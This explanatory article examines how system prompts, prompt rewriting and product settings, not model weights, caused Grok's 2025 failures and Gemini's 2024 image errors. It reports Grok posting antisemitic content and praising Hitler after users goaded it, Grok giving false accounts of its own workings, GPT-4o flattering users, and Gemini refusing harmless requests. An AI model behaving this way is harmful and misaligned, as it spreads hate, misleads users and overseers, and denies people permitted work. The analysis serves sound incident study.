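# AI failures caused by system prompts and product settings rather than model weights

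## What stands between a trained model and its user?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Grok consists of a trained model and the ordinary software and text around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system, because ChatGPT combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. The company that runs such a system can change much of the surrounding software and text within a day without changing the model. People investigating some well-known AI failures, including Gemini's historically inaccurate images of 2024 and Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025, have therefore examined this software and text as well as the model.

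### What training fixes

The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units with connections between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Training sets the weights by running examples through the network. An algorithm measures the error in the network's output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. This first stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Post-training then refines the model using smaller sets of model answers and rewards for good responses. Afterwards, the developer saves the weights and usually leaves them unchanged. Everyday use of the model, which engineers call inference, does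 not alter them.

A model with fixed weights can still behave very differently depending on the text it receives. A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. This probability is written p(next token | x; θ), where θ stands for the weights and x for all the text so far. Software picks a token, adds it to x and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Training determines θ but not x, which usually contains far more than the user typed.

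*Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026), a review of 287 papers on instructions added to a model's input, gives the example of a student who wants a homework essay about Taylor Swift. If the input contains only that request, a typical chatbot would write the essay. If the input opens with an instruction to avoid content about real public figures, a model with the same weights should refuse the same request.

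The product layer, which critics call a wrapper, is everything between the weights and the user that can change without retraining: instructions, prompt rewriting, context, filters, settings and the software that serves the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the same boundary for legal purposes. It defines a model as its trained parameters plus the architecture that uses them. This excludes system prompts, retrieved documents and temperature, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token. Some filters are word lists and others are small trained networks, but both belong to the product layer because an operator can replace either without retraining the model that answers.

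Companies' labels do not reliably separate a model from the product built around it. OpenAI published a "Model Card" for GPT-3 and "System Cards" from GPT-4 onward, while Google's "Model Card" for Gemini 3 Pro also covers safety filtering in the product. The distinction can still matter greatly in court. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because it found that components of their system had elicited the behaviour.

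### The path of a request

When someone types a question into a chat app, the app's software puts a system prompt in front of it. This is a set of standing instructions from the operator that can set the assistant's tone, list its tools and rule out topics. System prompts can be long. Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis (2026), in *Configuration, Not Conscience*, compared five system prompts that Anthropic, the maker of Claude, had published with leaked versions for the same models. The published texts averaged about 3,100 words and the leaked ones about 20,200. Most of the difference was directions for using tools. Nobody has verified the leaks, but some gap is to be expected because Anthropic publishes only one version per current model on its *System prompts* page, used in some chats with web search off, and says that other chats run on versions it does not publish.

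A system prompt is text, so editing it takes minutes, plus whatever review the company requires. That review may be minimal. Igor Babuschkin of xAI, the company behind Grok, attributed one change to an employee who pushed it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. An edit applies to every conversation that uses the prompt. Edits to Claude's system prompt affect its web, desktop and mobile apps, but not outside developers who reach the model through its programming interface (API). According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT in April 2025, when it had a single default personality.

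A model often receives instructions from others besides the operator. Neumann and colleagues describe a "prompt stack" in which the model's maker sets baseline rules, a business building on the model adds its own, and users add lasting preferences, which have the lowest priority. An answer can reflect all three sets of instructions, though none of the three parties sees everything the others wrote.

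Next the software gathers context from earlier turns of the conversation, files, posts in the same thread, and search results. The operator's engineers decide what to collect, and any new rule they add affects every request that triggers it. But they don't write most of the content, so the model's input can change without anyone at the company changing anything. When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web and picked up a viral meme about itself, according to an xAI statement that Willison quotes. xAI responded by editing the prompt.

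Context matters even more for agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools. A harness is the software that runs a model as an agent and manages its tools, memory and settings. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the harness OpenAI built for its programming agent, Codex. Before the user's message, the harness supplies base instructions, a list of tools, a description of the agent's permissions, any standing instructions from the developer or user, and a note of the current folder. Each item has a role that determines how much weight the model should give it. From highest to lowest priority, the roles are system, developer, user and assistant.

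The model then either answers or requests a tool call, such as reading a file. If it requests a call, the harness runs it, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again, possibly hundreds of times for one user request. When the accumulated text grows too long, the harness replaces it with a shorter substitute. A mistake anywhere in this code changes the model's input, and the user may notice only that the work is worse. Part of the harness runs on the user's computer and part of the prompt comes from OpenAI's servers, so a fix may require a new release of the program, a change on the servers, or both.

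Some products also use software or one model to edit the user's request before another model receives it. This is called prompt rewriting, and it is common in image generation. Google's *Use prompt rewriter* documentation describes a language model that adds detail to requests for its Imagen image models. The rewriter is on by default for several versions, and the interface returns the rewritten text only when the original is shorter than 30 words, so someone who writes a request of 30 words or more cannot see what the image model received.

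Rewriting image requests can do more than improve the pictures. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* describes ChatGPT rewriting requests partly to make them comply with company guidelines, for example by removing the names of public figures. Microsoft applied such rewriting by default to every DALL-E 3 request on its Azure cloud service, and warned that the same request could produce many different images because the rewriting model's output varies. The operator can edit the rewriter's instructions as quickly as any other prompt, and a bad edit affects every request that passes through, including those that needed no rewriting.

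Anthropic tells developers that the weights behind a given model name are fixed, but the software around them can change, including the request router, the safety classifiers and the logic for choosing tokens. According to its documentation, an update to this software is the most likely cause when a previously stable model starts to behave oddly. Only the provider's engineers can make these updates, which can affect outside developers as well as users of the company's own apps.

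Filters check the model's output and block or alter text or images that break a rule. Many products also filter requests, to stop forbidden ones before they reach the model. Safety staff can add a term to a blocklist in minutes, but a new trained classifier takes longer because it needs examples and tests. Either change affects all the traffic that passes through the filter, and it is hard to notice from outside because an answer that used to appear simply stops appearing, or one that used to be blocked starts to appear.

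Last, the product shows the answer to one person in a private chat or publishes it. Grok also replies publicly from an account on the social network X, so many people can read a bad answer before anyone at the company has seen it. The operator can quickly switch off automatic posting, but existing posts stay up until someone deletes them, and copies may remain after that.

### Editing, swapping and retraining

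An operator who dislikes a system's output has three main remedies: update the model, edit the system prompt, or roll back to an earlier saved version of the model, prompt or program. OpenAI's trouble with GPT-4o in April 2025 involved all three. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing an update on Thursday, April 24, that turned out to make the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulses. The rollout finished on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and late that night staff edited the system prompt, which reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began rolling back the model, which took around 24 hours, partly because they wanted to keep the service stable.

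The third remedy was new training. OpenAI's early assessment was that changes to post-training had caused the fault, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. Repairing that means adjusting the rewards, training again and testing the result. OpenAI had made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in roughly a year, so retraining takes weeks or months, whereas the prompt edit took hours and the swap about a day.

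The remedies differ in what they change as well as in speed. Editing the prompt changes the input x but not the weights θ, so any tendency in the weights remains. Swapping in an older model replaces θ entirely, which brings back both that model's good behaviour and its faults. It also requires someone to have kept the old weights, as Anthropic has committed to do for every model it releases publicly. Swaps can also happen automatically. In late 2025, Anthropic offered developers short names that pointed to the newest saved version of a model, so an application could switch to different weights overnight with no change to its own code. Of the three remedies, only retraining changes the tendency itself, and it can disturb other behaviour, as the thumbs-up reward did.

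### Failures that return and failures that are new

In software engineering, a regression is the loss of previously acceptable behaviour after a change. The GPT-4o update was a regression that came from new weights. A reintroduced failure is a narrower kind of regression, in which previously prevented behaviour returns after a change outside the weights.

A suppressed behaviour can return in two ways. First, the operator may remove or weaken whatever was preventing it, such as a line in the system prompt or a filter. *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (Willison, 2025) compares system prompts to warning signs, each of which hints that somebody once did something foolish. Much of the prompt can be read as a list of what the model did before its makers told it not to. If that is right, an editor who deletes a puzzling line may be deleting the only thing preventing an old fault. Second,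 post-training may have made the behaviour rare without removing the model's capacity for it, so a new instruction or an unlucky piece of context can bring it out again.

The product layer can also create a failure that the model would not have produced from the user's request alone. For example, a rewriting step may add a detail that the user did not ask for, which the image model then draws faithfully. Removing that step fixes the failure. If the product layer has instead reintroduced a failure that a safeguard used to prevent, the repair is to restore the safeguard or build a better one. Real incidents do not always fit one category, and Grok's posts and Gemini's pictures both need a closer look before being classified.

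### Two readings

One reading of these incidents is that they are the easy kind of AI failure, because the faulty part is often a sentence that a person can read and delete, whereas a fault in the weights can't be traced to a particular line of text. Lucas Hansen, cofounder of the nonprofit CivAI, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, that changing Grok's system prompt can alter its behaviour quickly, without a full update. If this reading is correct, repairs should take hours or days, and they should hold.

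The other reading is that the incidents show that safety depends on parts that break easily. If one employee can add a safeguard in a minute, another can remove it just as quickly, and prompts are edited often. Patsakis and colleagues counted an average of 1,300 to 1,400 words added or removed per release in Anthropic's published prompts. Neumann and colleagues warn of a "false sense of control", since a readable instruction does not guarantee the behaviour it describes. Developers' answer is to combine safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring so that the failure of one does little damage, a strategy that the *International AI Safety Report*'s second key update (2025) calls defence-in-depth. The second reading is stronger for incidents in which a small edit got past all of those layers, or in which the same product failed again after its repair.

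The readings are compatible up to a point, because a system prompt or product setting can be both quick to fix and quick to break. Which reading deserves more weight depends on how often failures occur and how much effect they have before someone fixes them.

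## What went wrong when Grok's instructions changed in 2025?

Grok failed publicly three times in the first seven months of 2025, and each time xAI blamed a change in the bot's instructions. In February an employee added a line that protected xAI's owner, Elon Musk, from an unflattering answer. In May someone bypassed the company's review process, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about baseball and television. In July a software update added old instructions to the prompt, and by the next day Grok was praising Hitler.

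The May and July failures happened on the public @grok account on X. Users tag the account in a post, often asking something like "is this real?", and the bot replies in the thread, usually in under 450 characters. The model's input therefore includes strangers' posts as well as xAI's instructions. Grok also has a private chat tab, where only the user sees the answers.

### February: an instruction to ignore certain sources

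xAI released Grok 3 in February, and within days users were sharing answers that embarrassed the company. When users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, Grok 3 listed Donald Trump first. An xAI employee called this a "really terrible and bad failure", according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). Staff added a prompt line that stopped Grok from commenting on death penalty cases, and promised a permanent fix once they had found the root cause.

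Grok had also been naming Musk as the biggest spreader of misinformation on X. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, recounts that on February 23, users who asked to see Grok's reasoning found another new instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The instruction did not work very well. Jones (2025), in *Is AI chatbot Grok censoring criticism of Elon Musk and Donald Trump?*, describes an archived conversation in which Grok answered that it lacked the data to name anyone definitively, but still called Musk "a notable contender" and repeated the instruction to the user. An instruction about sources can change how a model uses its search results, but it doesn't erase what the model learned about Musk in training.

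Igor Babuschkin attributed this change to an employee who had not asked anyone for confirmation. He described the employee as a newcomer from OpenAI who had not absorbed xAI's culture, and wrote that Musk was not involved and that xAI reverted the line once users pointed it out. The Decoder adds that reviewers reportedly missed the line before a larger update went out, so the change may have gone through some kind of review after all. Babuschkin also cited the readable prompt as evidence of openness, though the prompt contained an instruction never to display it. He said this was to keep the text from slipping into answers by accident.

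The product layer caused this failure, because the new line suppressed an answer that the model had been giving. Deleting the line should have restored that answer, and at first it did, as Jones found in early March when Grok named Musk without hedging. But by April 13 Grok had become cautious again. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both kept telling The Decoder that the largest source was hard to identify, even when it rephrased the question and asked follow-ups. The Decoder's later article, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), says the answers stayed softened after xAI removed the line, but Jones's result suggests that they recovered first and softened again some weeks later.

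Nobody outside xAI knows why. The company said the prompt had not changed in the meantime. The Decoder suspected fine-tuning, a form of post-training, or an adjustment to the probabilities the software uses to pick words. When it called for more openness about such methods, Babuschkin answered "Good point". The cause may also have been more ordinary, since Grok's answers varied with the wording of the question and depended partly on what it found online, which changes from week to week. A few screenshots aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

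### May: an edit that got around review

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, someone changed the @grok account's prompt so that it would "provide a specific response on a political topic", according to xAI's statement, which VentureBeat printed in full. The topic was the claim that white South Africans are the victims of a genocide. A South African court and experts have rejected the claim, and Musk has amplified it.

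Grok brought up South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. One user had asked how many times HBO had renamed its streaming service, and another had asked about a baseball player's salary history, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. CNBC reporters reproduced the behaviour. When users complained that a reply was off topic, Grok would apologise and then immediately bring up South Africa again.

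xAI did not name the person responsible or publish the text of the edit. The nearest thing to it is a passage that Grok produced for Zeynep Tufekci, a Princeton professor. As Futurism reported, this purported system prompt directed Grok to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide'". It is weak evidence, because language models often invent plausible text when users ask about their own workings, and Grok's accounts of itself that week did not agree. It told CNBC that nobody had programmed it to promote the claim. Later, once xAI had published its explanation, it told another user that a "rogue employee" had altered its prompts.

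If the text Tufekci received was accurate, Grok only partly followed it. One reply, to a question about a pitcher's pay, called the claim "highly debated" and added that South African courts and officials had described it as imagined. The edit seems to have affected what Grok talked about much more than what it concluded. Nothing suggests that the model would have brought up South Africa under a baseball post without the edit, so this failure also came from the product layer. Restoring the earlier prompt ended it, and by the next day Grok was answering normally.

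Around May 15, in the same week, Grok also told a user it was "skeptical" that the Nazis had murdered six million Jews, saying that people can manipulate numbers for political ends. The Decoder suggested that this answer was a side effect of the same edit, since the purported prompt also called for scepticism towards "mainstream narratives". xAI did not say whether the edit and the answer were connected.

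The company first commented in public on the evening of May 15, as CNBC Africa reported. It admitted that someone had circumvented its existing review process for prompt changes, and promised to do three things:

- publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, so that the public could comment on every change
- add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review
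- set up a monitoring team, working around the clock, to respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed

Soon after the public repository opened, developers almost accepted an outsider's proposal to put a "white genocide" instruction back into the prompt, according to NZCity. The main evidence on whether the promised controls worked comes from what happened in July.

### July: the edit that everyone could read

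By the summer, Musk was openly trying to change Grok's politics. In June, he accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" after it answered that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. He then asked X users for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to use in training. On July 4, he announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly".

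At 7:01 PM Eastern time on July 6, xAI added new lines to Grok's prompts on GitHub. The Verge's *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'* quotes several of them. For questions about current events or subjective claims, Grok was to look for sources representing all parties and assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. It was not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, "as long as they are well substantiated". It was also not to mention these instructions unless a user asked directly.

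On the morning of July 8, Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Grok had called electing more Democrats "detrimental" and had cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

However, some of the bad answers came before these lines appeared on GitHub. That weekend a user asked whether a particular group was putting subversive themes into Hollywood films, and Grok answered yes and pointed to Jewish executives. It also blamed cuts by Musk and Trump to the weather services for deaths in that weekend's Texas floods, so its answers had not simply moved to the right. The GitHub timestamp doesn't show which instructions Grok had when it gave these answers. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that xAI updated the repository by hand. The new lines may therefore have gone live before they appeared there.

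### July: sixteen hours of old instructions

The second change came at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday, July 7, roughly 31 hours after the GitHub edit. xAI updated code "upstream" of the @grok bot, meaning code that runs before the model receives the request. The update reactivated code that the company had abandoned, and this code added eleven old instructions to the model's input.

xAI gave this account in a statement on X in the night of July 11 to 12, *Update on where has @grok been & what happened on July 8th* (2025). The full list of eleven instructions and the exact time of the shutdown come from a copy on an unofficial website. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes long passages of the statement, which match the copy on the update, the update's 16-hour duration and the lines that xAI blamed.

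Much of the list was harmless. Grok had to reply in the language of the post, make clear when it was guessing, avoid stating the obvious and not promise users any actions, such as changes to their accounts. Two lines required it to mention any news or backstory related to the post and barred it from giving links or citations. Other lines described Grok as "maximally based" (internet slang for being unapologetic about one's opinions), extremely sceptical of mainstream authority and media, and unafraid of giving offence. The last two instructions were to match the tone of the post and to write like an engaging human.

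In the prompts it had published in May, xAI also told Grok that it was "extremely skeptical", as The Verge reported in *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*.

The worst replies came on Tuesday, July 8. A troll account using the name Cindy Steinberg had posted a remark celebrating the deaths of children in the Texas floods. Grok's replies pointed to the surname and added "every damn time", a phrase that antisemites use about Jewish names. A user then asked which 20th-century figure was best suited to deal with "this problem". Grok named Hitler, and when another user asked why, it recommended rounding people up and sending them to camps. It also adopted the name "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein.

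NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes how neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust and other users prompted it to write violent rape narratives. Members of Congress later wrote to Musk that Grok had repeated one antisemitic trope more than 100 times in an hour (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). Turkey blocked some access to Grok after the bot insulted the country's president, and Poland said it would report xAI to the European Commission.

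xAI's staff noticed the replies that morning and began to investigate. At about 3:13 PM they disabled the bot on X, a little over 16 hours after the update. The shutdown was not quite clean. Text replies stopped first, and for a while Grok answered users with images alone, the last of them at 5:43 PM, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk is trying to blame Grok's Nazi rants on rogue X* (2025). The private tab kept working throughout.

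Grok's own explanations were again unreliable. Around 3 PM it posted that its earlier replies were an error "from an earlier model iteration", although xAI later said the cause was independent of the underlying model. The web version first denied having posted "Heil Hitler", then blamed a troll for exploiting a weakness in its prompt.

### How an instruction about tone amplified hostile posts

xAI blamed three of the eleven lines. The first told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand a post's "tone, context and language" and to reflect them in its answer. The third read, in part, "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging". CNN's Gold, in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts*, and Willison (2025) reproduce the same three lines.

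None of these instructions mentions Jews, Hitler or violence. Their effect depended on the other text in the model's input. In a thread about football they might have produced friendly banter, but when someone tagged @grok under a hateful post, the instruction to reflect that post's tone made a hateful reply more likely. According to xAI, the bot prioritized matching earlier posts in the thread when it should have answered responsibly or refused.

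The line about being engaging discouraged refusals, because a refusal is one of the least engaging replies Grok could give. xAI said the line led Grok to ignore its "core values" in some circumstances to hold the user's interest. The same line also included an instruction not to repeat information already in the post. xAI did not explain what effect this part had, but it plausibly made things worse, because Grok had to add something new and angry to match the tone of an angry post without repeating it.

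The effect could also build on itself. xAI found that the lines reinforced leanings that users had already triggered, including hate speech in the same thread. Once Grok had posted a hostile reply, other users could quote and answer it, and later requests in that thread could include it. This would help explain how the bot went from remarks about a surname to recommending camps within a short exchange.

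Musk put more of the blame on users. On July 9 he wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", and he later blamed "a system prompt regression that allowed people to manipulate Grok into saying crazy things", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was 'manipulated' into praising Hitler*. "Regression" is fair, even if Grok's earlier behaviour was only less bad. "Manipulate" fits only some cases. Many people were trying to provoke the bot, and the question about a 20th-century figure was a leading one. But Engadget reported that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, and in the exchange NPR described, Grok itself drew attention to the surname. Posts on X can also contain text that readers don't see, so a screenshot may omit part of what prompted a reply.

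### What the ablation could establish

xAI said that it identified the three lines through "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes one part of a system at a time to see which part causes an effect. For a prompt, engineers would take the threads that had produced antisemitic replies and run them through the model again with all eleven lines in place. Because the software picks words partly at random, they would run each thread many times and record how often the bad replies appeared. They would then delete one line, repeat the runs and compare the rates. If deleting the line about tone makes the replies much rarer, that line was contributing.

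This is strong evidence that outsiders could not have produced, since only xAI had the full prompt and the software that assembled the threads. After deleting the appended lines, xAI also simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies and reported that the problem was gone.

Deleting one line at a time can mislead engineers, though. If either of two lines is enough to make Grok imitate a hateful thread, deleting just one won't stop the bad replies, so each line seems harmless when deleted alone. Engineers can find such pairs only by deleting lines in combination, and eleven lines allow 2,048 combinations. xAI's phrase "ablations and experiments" may mean that it tested some of these. It did not say how many runs it made, how often the bad replies appeared with and without each line, or whether the three lines caused the bad replies separately or only together.

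The statement also doesn't mention the July 6 edit. If that edit was in the prompt during all of the tests, the ablation shows which of the eleven old lines mattered alongside the new ones, but not whether the old lines would have been enough on their own.

### Which change did the damage?

Many accounts treat July's two changes as one, or mention only the first. NPR and Czopek both attributed the behaviour to the weekend's instruction about politically incorrect claims. They were writing before xAI's statement, when the GitHub edit was the only change outsiders could see. Willison later checked the published history of Grok's prompts and found that it did not include one of the three lines xAI blamed, the one about telling it "like it is" and not fearing to offend.

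Some confusion remained after the statement. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that the outdated instructions told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect statements, but that wording comes from the July 6 edit.

| | GitHub edit | Appended instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Published Sunday, July 6, about 4 PM Pacific | Monday, July 7, about 11 PM Pacific |
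| Route | xAI added lines to the system prompt | A code update revived abandoned code |
| Main effect sought | Distrust of media viewpoints, willingness to make "politically incorrect" claims | A bolder personality and replies that suit the thread |
| Public at the time | Yes | No sign of the "tell it like it is" line |
| Afterwards | xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line on July 8, then published a stricter version | xAI deleted all eleven lines |

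The timing favours xAI's explanation. The new lines had been public for more than a day before the code update, while the praise of Hitler that journalists documented dates from July 8, after the update. Grok's behaviour under xAI's revised prompt also supports the explanation. That prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims, but now on the condition that they rest on "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". After Grok returned to X with the revised prompt, Engadget found it rebuffing users who wanted "MechaHitler" back. An instruction to be politically incorrect was evidently not enough by itself to cause the July 8 posts. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the revised prompt also told Grok to avoid engaging with users who seemed to be provoking it.

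The GitHub edit may still have contributed. Unless xAI had already withdrawn it, the model received both sets of instructions on July 8, and they encouraged similar behaviour. The edit told Grok to distrust the media and make politically incorrect claims, while the other set told it to be sceptical of mainstream authority and unafraid of giving offence. xAI removed the politically incorrect line that day, which suggests that someone at the company suspected it had played a part. The bot also went offline that day, so outsiders had little chance to see how it behaved with the older instructions but without that line.

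A direct test would run the same threads under four conditions: neither change, the GitHub edit alone, the appended lines alone, and both. If the bad replies appeared only with both, each change would have been necessary, and dividing the responsibility between them would make little sense. xAI reported no such comparison in its statement. I suspect the appended lines were the main cause, because of the timing and the ablation, but the GitHub edit could have contributed nothing, been necessary, or had some effect in between.

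The remaining possible cause is the model itself. The Hollywood answer came before the code update and perhaps before the GitHub edit too, so neither change clearly explains it. A leading question may have been enough to produce it. xAI maintained that the July failure was independent of the underlying language model, but on July 12, the day its apology was making news, Musk complained that he had spent several hours trying to fix Grok's politics through the system prompt. He blamed "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level", in a post that Maginative (2025) reproduced. If he was right, the old instructions brought out something that was already in the weights, and deleting them did not remove it.

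## Why did Gemini draw historically false pictures in 2024?

In February 2024, when users asked Google's Gemini for pictures of America's founders, popes or German soldiers from 1943, it often showed people who could not have belonged to those groups, such as an Indian woman as pope. Outside reports suggest this happened because software added ethnicities to users' requests before the image model received them, a practice called prompt rewriting.

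Google announced image generation for its chatbot, then called Bard, on February 1 in *Gemini Pro in Bard now available in MENA along other features* (2024). About three weeks later, a post on X with pictures of non-white Founding Fathers went viral, and Elon Musk and the psychologist Jordan Peterson amplified the criticism, according to The Washington Post's *Google takes down Gemini AI image generator* (2024). On Wednesday, February 21, Google conceded that Gemini was "missing the mark". The next day it paused all images of people and promised an improved version "soon", in a statement that Fortune (2024) reproduced. Google began restoring the feature to paying users about six months later.

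### How a request became a false picture

Google built Gemini's image feature on Imagen 2, a separate model that drew the pictures, according to *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024), a public explanation of the failure by senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* (2024) compares the chat model to a manager who takes a request, adds an interpretation and passes it on to Imagen 2.

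Anonymous Google employees gave the most detailed description of the middle step to Mike Solana for *Google's Culture of Fear*. They said that when Gemini recognised a request for a picture, it sent the request to a smaller language model used only for rewriting. This model would turn "show me an auto mechanic" into several descriptions, including an Asian mechanic laughing in overalls and a Native American mechanic in a hard hat. The image model then checked the descriptions for forbidden content, drew the pictures and checked those too. Solana's outlet, Pirate Wires, is openly hostile to Google's diversity policies, and Google has not confirmed the account, so the details are uncertain.

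The viral post included the request "a portrait of a Founding Father of America". Nobody has published the rewritten text for it, but a step like the one Solana's sources described would work roughly like this:

1. Gemini recognises that the user wants a picture and passes the request to the rewriter.
2. The request mentions a person but states no ethnicity, so the rewriter produces four versions, such as "a portrait of a Black Founding Father in colonial dress" and "a portrait of an Asian Founding Father in colonial dress".
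3. Imagen 2 receives those four versions instead of the user's words, and draws what each describes.
4. Gemini shows the user the four pictures.

The pictures in the post fit this pattern. They showed a Native American man in a traditional headdress, a Black man, an Asian man and another darker-skinned man, all in colonial-era clothes.

The same procedure works well for the mechanic, because a mechanic can be of any ethnicity, but the founders' ethnicity is a matter of record even though the request doesn't state it. A sensible rewriter would choose the ethnicity and sex of the person in the picture from a probability distribution that depends on the request. For a mechanic that distribution is wide, while for a Founding Father nearly all of the probability falls on white men. A general demand for a range of people amounts to using one wide distribution for every request. This also explains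 the false pictures of German soldiers. The Decoder reported that a request for a "photo of a German soldier 1943" could return Black and Asian people in Nazi-like uniforms.

A fairly mild rule could have caused all this. If a rewriter picked one of four ethnic groups for each picture, with equal odds, nearly a third of four-picture sets would contain no white person (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32). Users post the strangest results, so the viral screenshots don't show how common the problem was. Before the pause, a Washington Post reporter got white people from Gemini for prompts that included an engineer, a teacher, a handsome man and a gay couple. A reporter for The Verge asked for "an American woman" and got a set that included two white-looking women, according to a copy of the article on downes.ca.

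Some of the examples were also more false than others. The Catholic Church bars women from becoming pope, but The Washington Post noted that several cardinals considered contenders for the papacy were Black. It also noted that archaeologists have found evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. A set of pictures can still mislead if it makes a rare case look typical, even when each person in it is barely possible.

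### What Google admitted and what it left out

Raghavan gave two causes the day after the pause. First, Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but this tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". Second, over time the model had become "way more cautious than we intended" and refused some harmless requests because it wrongly treated them as sensitive.

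Raghavan never mentioned prompt rewriting, and his word "tuning" is ambiguous. It can mean fine-tuning, which changes a model's weights, or adjusting the instructions given to a model. Michigan Public (2024) reported a "fine-tuning" error, though Raghavan had not used that term. WSVN's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* called his post a "partial explanation".

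Google has confirmed that the feature used Imagen 2, that staff deliberately made it show a range of people, and that they failed to make exceptions for cases where a range was wrong. The claim that they did this by rewriting users' requests comes from outsiders. Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* states it as fact, while The Decoder wrote only that Google "appears" to use such a mechanism.

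Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face and a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, gave The Washington Post two possible explanations. Google might have been adding ethnic terms to users' requests, perhaps at random. Or it might have been generating, say, ten pictures, ranking them by skin tone, and showing the four with the darkest-skinned people. Google declined to answer the newspaper's questions.

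Words added to the prompt explain the picture of a Founding Father in a Native American headdress much more easily than ranking does. Ranking can only promote pictures that the image model has already drawn, and Imagen 2 would presumably seldom draw such a picture unless its input called for it.

Either way, the fault would lie outside Imagen 2, and a little direct evidence supports this. The Tom's Guide reporter asked for people from medieval England in ImageFX, another Google tool that used Imagen 2 but not Gemini, and got historically plausible pictures. This was a crude ablation that kept the image model but removed the chat model and whatever Google had attached to it. If Imagen 2's training had caused the errors in Gemini's pictures of medieval England, they should have appeared in ImageFX too. However, this was one reporter's informal test on one subject, and ImageFX may have had settings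 of its own.

If Solana's sources are right, the word "tuning" may have been literally accurate too. They said Google had trained the small rewriter on examples generated by a third model, which had been given a diversity instruction several pages long. Google would then have changed the rewriter's weights, but it could have replaced the rewriter without retraining Gemini or Imagen 2, so the fault still belongs to the product layer. The same sources said people had warned the team about "overdiversification" before launch.

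Raghavan also reminded readers that chatbots hallucinate, or state falsehoods with no basis in their input. That defence doesn't fit well if the rewriting account is correct, because Imagen 2 drew what its input described, though the user never saw that input.

Adding an ethnicity to a request doesn't cause a model to refuse it, so the refusals need a separate explanation. *The Gemini Incident Continues*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes Gemini declining to draw a white drill rapper on the grounds that the music had roots in specific communities, then agreeing to draw a female one with a gun. Platformer cites a report that Gemini seemed to refuse every request for white men. The two faults made each other worse because a user who got an unwanted range of people could not reliably correct it by stating an ethnicity, although Raghavan wrote that a request for "a white veterinarian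 with a dog" should get exactly that.

Gemini also refused harmless text requests, such as one for the slogan of the Houthi movement. These don't involve an image model, so at least some of the excess caution probably came from the chat model, its instructions or its filters. If Raghavan's phrase "over time" means that Gemini grew more cautious after launch, somebody must have changed something, because weights don't change through use. But he gave no dates and may have been describing its development before launch. The LessWrong essay calls Raghavan's post "highly disingenuous" because it did not explain how the refusals came about or how Google could have missed them.

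### The bias that rewriting was meant to correct

Image models learn from huge collections of captioned pictures, mostly taken from the web. According to The Washington Post, those collections come mainly from the United States and Europe, and models trained on them reproduce the images that American and European internet users most often associate with a word. The results can be more skewed than reality. When the newspaper prompted Stable Diffusion XL, an openly available image model, for a person receiving social services, the model drew only non-white people, most with darker skin, although 63 percent of food stamp recipients in the United States are white.

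Baum and Villasenor (2024), in *Rendering misrepresentation*, found a similar problem in DALL-E 3 in the spring of 2024. They asked for "a successful person" 20 times, and every picture showed someone who appeared to be a young white man.

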